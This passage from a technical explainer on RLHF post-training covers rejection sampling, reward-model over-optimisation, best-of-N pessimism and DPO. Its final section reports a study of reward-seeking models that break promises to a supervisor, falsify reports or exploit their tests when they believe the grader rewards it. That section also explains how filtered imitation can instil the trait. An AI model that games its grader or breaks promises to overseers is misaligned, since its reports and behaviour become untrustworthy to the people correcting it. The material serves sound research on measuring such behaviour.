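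Later experiments compare versions of rejection sampling. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which kept the best of 32 responses, found that sampling from the latest model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model. That agrees with Chaudhry's result on freshness, although here the reward came from a learned model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead used adversarial training to make the reward model's scores more cautious, then tested rejection sampling on film reviews.

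| Responses sampled | Win rate, ordinary reward model | Win rate, cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Wins are counted against human-written text. The cautious model leads by 2.6 to 9.8 points, about as much as GRPO leads fine-tuning in Chaudhry's experiment, so a comparison of training methods could come out differently with another reward model. There seems to be no study that uses the same prompts, sampling budget and learned reward model for both methods, draws new samples for each, and has people judge the results.

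### How published recipes combine the methods

Developers of large models rarely use just one method. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* notes that the technique can follow instruction tuning, preference-based reinforcement learning or training with verifiers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses it to produce data for supervised fine-tuning. The developers sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round or the best one for a particular skill. They kept the response that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process as the models improved.

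*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for DeepSeek-R1 at each stage of training. The rejection-sampling stage came between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | After reinforcement learning with verifiers | After rejection sampling and fine-tuning | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
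| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 600,000 of the fine-tuning examples were correct reasoning responses sampled from the model after the earlier reinforcement learning. Developers also removed responses that mixed languages or were hard to read, problems that a check of the final answer would have missed. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. Guo and colleagues credit this broader data for the gains in code editing and conversation.

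The largest conversational gains came in the final stage. Training used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit the reward model. Reinforcement learning could therefore still add a lot after rejection sampling, though these figures don't establish that it added more than further rejection sampling with the same reward models would have.

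Even R1's reinforcement learning used somewhat stale data. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, which the developers split into 16 batches for successive updates. By the sixteenth update, the policy had changed 15 times since generating the responses. Reinforcement learning therefore differs from repeated rejection sampling partly in how stale its data is.

Reports from 2026 use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for different purposes. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that recommends products and videos, trains a specialist for each domain with GRPO, then uses rejection sampling to collect good responses from the specialists and train a single model on them. The report's reasons are that GRPO learns inefficiently from rare correct responses and concentrates the model on a few confident recommendations. The accuracy of the top recommendation did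 not always improve, and in two domains the changes on the shortest recommendation lists were often negative or close to zero.

*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model from November. Post-training begins with imitation of a stronger model and a short DPO run, then alternates reinforcement learning with brief fine-tuning on selected examples. The developers use fine-tuning to introduce particular abilities and reinforcement learning to sharpen them. This fits the theory, in which neither rejection sampling nor reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct response that the model never samples.

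Two other recent pipelines use on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) applies it after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning against reward models, verifiers and task success. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it as the last step, to combine two experts into one model. One expert is trained for reasoning and tool use and the other for alignment, each with short fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

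On-policy distillation serves the same purpose as OneReason's rejection-sampling stage, but the student generates the training responses, and the teacher can correct individual tokens even in a response that fails. This avoids stale samples and keeps information that would be lost by discarding failed responses. However, it requires a teacher that is already better at the task, and Beam's teachers come from reinforcement learning.

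## What happens when a policy is optimised too hard against its reward model

DeepSeek kept R1's training on preference rewards short because the policy otherwise learned to exploit the reward model. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. Over-optimisation also affects best-of-N selection, where no training takes place.

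### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Responses that score 2 then have an average true reward of 1, because true reward and error contribute equally to high scores. In general, the fraction of an increase in score that reflects higher true reward is, on average, the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the error.

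| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At every N, half of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward. The error makes selection less effective, but drawing more samples never lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proved the formula and pointed out that a decline in true reward must therefore have another cause.

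One possible explanation is heavy-tailed error, in which huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If true rewards are still normally distributed but errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, then a response that scores 2 has an average true reward of 0.72, one that scores 10 has 0.20, and one that scores 100 has 0.02. An error above 10 occurs about once in 32 draws, while a true reward above 5 occurs once in 3.5 million, so a score of 10 is nearly always due to error. As N grows, the winning score rises and the winner's true reward falls back towards the average.

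A KL penalty does little to prevent over-optimisation. A policy could behave like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise give only responses that score above a million. Its divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.09 nats, yet its proxy reward would be enormous and its true reward would barely change.

The other possible cause is error that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose the labelled answers had up to 300 words, and every 100 words added 1 point of quality. A reward model could learn this rule and apply it at any length. If words beyond 300 are padding, and every 100 of them lowers quality by 1 point, a 500-word answer has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 1. At 700 words, the rewards are 7 and −1. The reward model makes the same kind of error on every long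 answer, so a policy can learn to exploit it, but training on new comparisons of long answers would correct it. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to explain most of the decline in their experiments, though they did not test it separately from heavy-tailed error.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking the true reward throughout optimisation would take a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

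The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly over-optimisation erodes the gain. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, and each method has its own α and β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times d.

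With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples), with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

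Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A six-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's.

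A stronger KL penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but no measurable improvement in gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs. They warned that the finding could be sensitive to training settings, and it comes from a single setup. It still suggests that the penalty is not a reliable way to steer the policy towards better responses.

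Collecting new comparisons should help more. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model on new comparisons for each round, and α and β stay the same. The formula then predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k over a single round, or 1.39βd for four rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their fitted curve and did not test it.

### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

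At the same KL divergence, best-of-N had gained more and over-optimised more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses more divergence to achieve the same amount of optimisation, so over-optimising less at a given divergence does not make it safer.

Best-of-N changes the probability of a response only according to its reward, so two wordings with the same reward keep the same relative frequency. Reinforcement learning can change that frequency by accident, through sampling noise and shared parameters. Suppose a response contains 20 independent choices between equally common synonyms, and training happens to settle on one synonym for each. The divergence rises by 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats, without any change in reward. By the usual formula, best-of-N would need nearly three million samples to reach the same divergence.

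The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N in best-of-N, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

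Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling look much more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. In this comparison, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold score. A limit on KL divergence, such as 10 nats, may suit one method but not the other.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). In their formula, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

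Their model assumes that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards. The gain then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The proof bounds the gain in average reward in two ways, the first of which uses the KL budget. Rewards for the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is K nats, a standard inequality shows that its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

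The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean. The second term in the formula is this bound, adjusted for the randomness in how many responses suit the prompt.

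A policy can nearly reach the ceiling. If labellers compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, their choices determine the full ranking. The policy can then draw up to e^K suitable responses at random from this set and return the best. For large budgets, this comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The result has the same form with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, though it may take more comparisons to appear.

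More data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If p is 0.01, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 lifts the data ceiling only from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. The budget K is best set close to log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling.

Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is about log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M.

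Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the proxies' training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

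This peak clearly grows logarithmically with M in some form, but the square root is harder to confirm because √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage over log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, √(log M) explained 95% to 96% of the variation across the two smaller proxies, and log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better.

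The results also held when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the reward-tilted policy, but they trained no policy and used no human labels. The reported fits are for the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on K rests mainly on the theory. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a decline. In the matching construction, the proxy is the average reward given the data, and optimising too hard against it does no damage. A real network extrapolates less accurately, and its extrapolation errors cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

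### The dispute over large N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N sampling when the reward model is accurate on typical responses but can be badly wrong on rare ones. It bounds how far the true reward of best-of-N falls short of a better policy's. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other part is √N · ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. This part grows with N because best-of-N can make a rare response up to N times more likely.

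Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal method can reach order ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The problem is that raising N improves the search for good responses but weakens the protection against misleading ones.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more heavily. The optimal policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by

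max{0, (r − λ)/β},

where the number λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward r, whereas in the reward-tilted policy it grows exponentially. The algorithm draws N responses to estimate λ and then applies rejection sampling. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as the range of rewards divided by β, while exact sampling from the KL-tilted policy can need exponentially many.

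The earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows the difference if we add a flawed response. The reference policy gives this response once in 10,000 times, and it has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 10.

| Method | Chance of the flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.70 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.0% | 1.98 |
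| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 0.74 |
| KL-tilted policy, β = 1 | 44% | 0.75 |
| χ²-regularised policy, β = 1 | 0.1% | 1.31 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.1% | 2.00 |

Best-of-100 does very well, but best-of-10,000 loses nearly all of that improvement. The χ² policy avoids this loss however many samples it draws, but at this β it still often gives the fair response.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method on grade-school mathematics, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. They used 8,192 samples for best-of-N and the best β they found for the pessimistic method.

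| Reward model | Lift in accuracy, best-of-N | Lift in accuracy, pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1% | 12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest two. Many differences across all the tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured pessimism by tuning β but not N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the advantage is small because these answers are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

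Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 with the result described earlier, that a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because the worst cases in the first paper, which Block also co-wrote, rely on rare responses with unusually high true rewards. Missing one of these can greatly reduce the average reward but hardly affects how often the chosen response beats a typical one.

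According to both papers, too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than the χ² method. Their method draws N responses and returns one at random from the top 1/M, where the developer now sets M. No response can then become much more than M times as likely as before, and raising N only makes the cutoff more precise. With M = 10, the win rate according to the reward model approaches 95%. Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method can have a much larger shortfall in win rate than theirs.

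The choice between the methods depends on whether an exceptional response is worth much more than a good one. For ordinary chat it usually isn't, and a moderate N or a random choice from the top few per cent should be enough. A search for a rare, valuable solution is closer to the case Huang and colleagues had in mind. All these methods still need a setting that reflects how reliable the reward model is, and developers have to estimate that reliability from trusted labels.

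### Ensembles

Pessimism can also come from disagreement among several reward models. The simplest ensemble averages their scores. In the example of equal normal variances, averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, so five-sixths of any proxy gain is real instead of half. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the share is only 62.5%, and adding more models cannot raise it above two-thirds.

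A more conservative ensemble uses the lowest score from any of its models, so a flawed response scores highly only if every model overrates it. This works well against errors peculiar to one model, including many heavy-tailed ones, but does little about errors the models share. For example, if they all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a 700-word answer.

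Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. In *Helping or herding?* (2023, cited by Huang and colleagues), Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Varying the training data should therefore help more than adding models trained on the same pairs.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can also be optimised too hard, even though it never samples new responses and scores them with a reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

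Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence from the reference policy grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO's fixed target for the gap between implicit rewards probably helped.

Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the good fit is little evidence about the mechanism. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the gaps in coverage described earlier. They reproduced the effect in a small artificial problem with a single preference pair, where all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

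Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so they were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation either, so longer answers were not the only cause. Developers who use DPO need to judge samples from several checkpoints, because the loss can fall while responses get worse.

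### Selecting flawed responses and learning to seek reward

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any flawed response it returns is one the reference policy could already produce. Lowering N or replacing the reward model removes the problem. Training changes the weights, so whatever strategy earned the reward can carry over to new tasks. One such strategy is to work out what the grader (the process that scores responses) will reward and then do that.

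*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Earning a high reward does not by itself make a model reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that simply does what they want behaves identically to a reward-seeking one, so ordinary evaluations cannot tell the two apart.

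To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which say that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. Neither set of documents describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. If each copy adopts the style that its own documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

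Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model did. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader increased during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

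Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended on the grader far more than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

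The measure was also higher in models known to cheat. After reinforcement learning that taught them to exploit their tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These experiments cover a few models and mostly coding tasks, and the o3 run was not RLHF, so they don't show how much reward-seeking a preference-trained reward model would produce.

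They also do not compare reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but the latter is probably prone to over-optimisation too. Suppose 5% of a model's responses reason about the grader, and the filter accepts these twice as often as the rest. If the model imitates the accepted responses perfectly, the odds of such reasoning double in each round, and after five rounds 63% of responses contain it. Best-of-N would also return these responses more often, but it does not train the model, which would still produce them only 5% of the time.

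Højmark and colleagues showed with their own test models that filtered imitation can instil the trait. To make the grader-pleasing model, they prompted gpt-oss-120b to serve the grader, kept the runs whose final action did so, rewrote the reasoning to present this as the model's own aim, and fine-tuned on the result. Because they deliberately produced the trait through the prompt and the rewriting, the experiment does not show how often it would arise by accident.

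Reward-seeking may also persist after the usual remedies for over-optimisation. If a reward model overrates long answers, new comparisons can correct it, and the policy then no longer earns extra reward for writing them. But a reward-seeking policy can adapt to the corrected reward model and score well again, while its behaviour still depends on what it expects the reward model to score highly.
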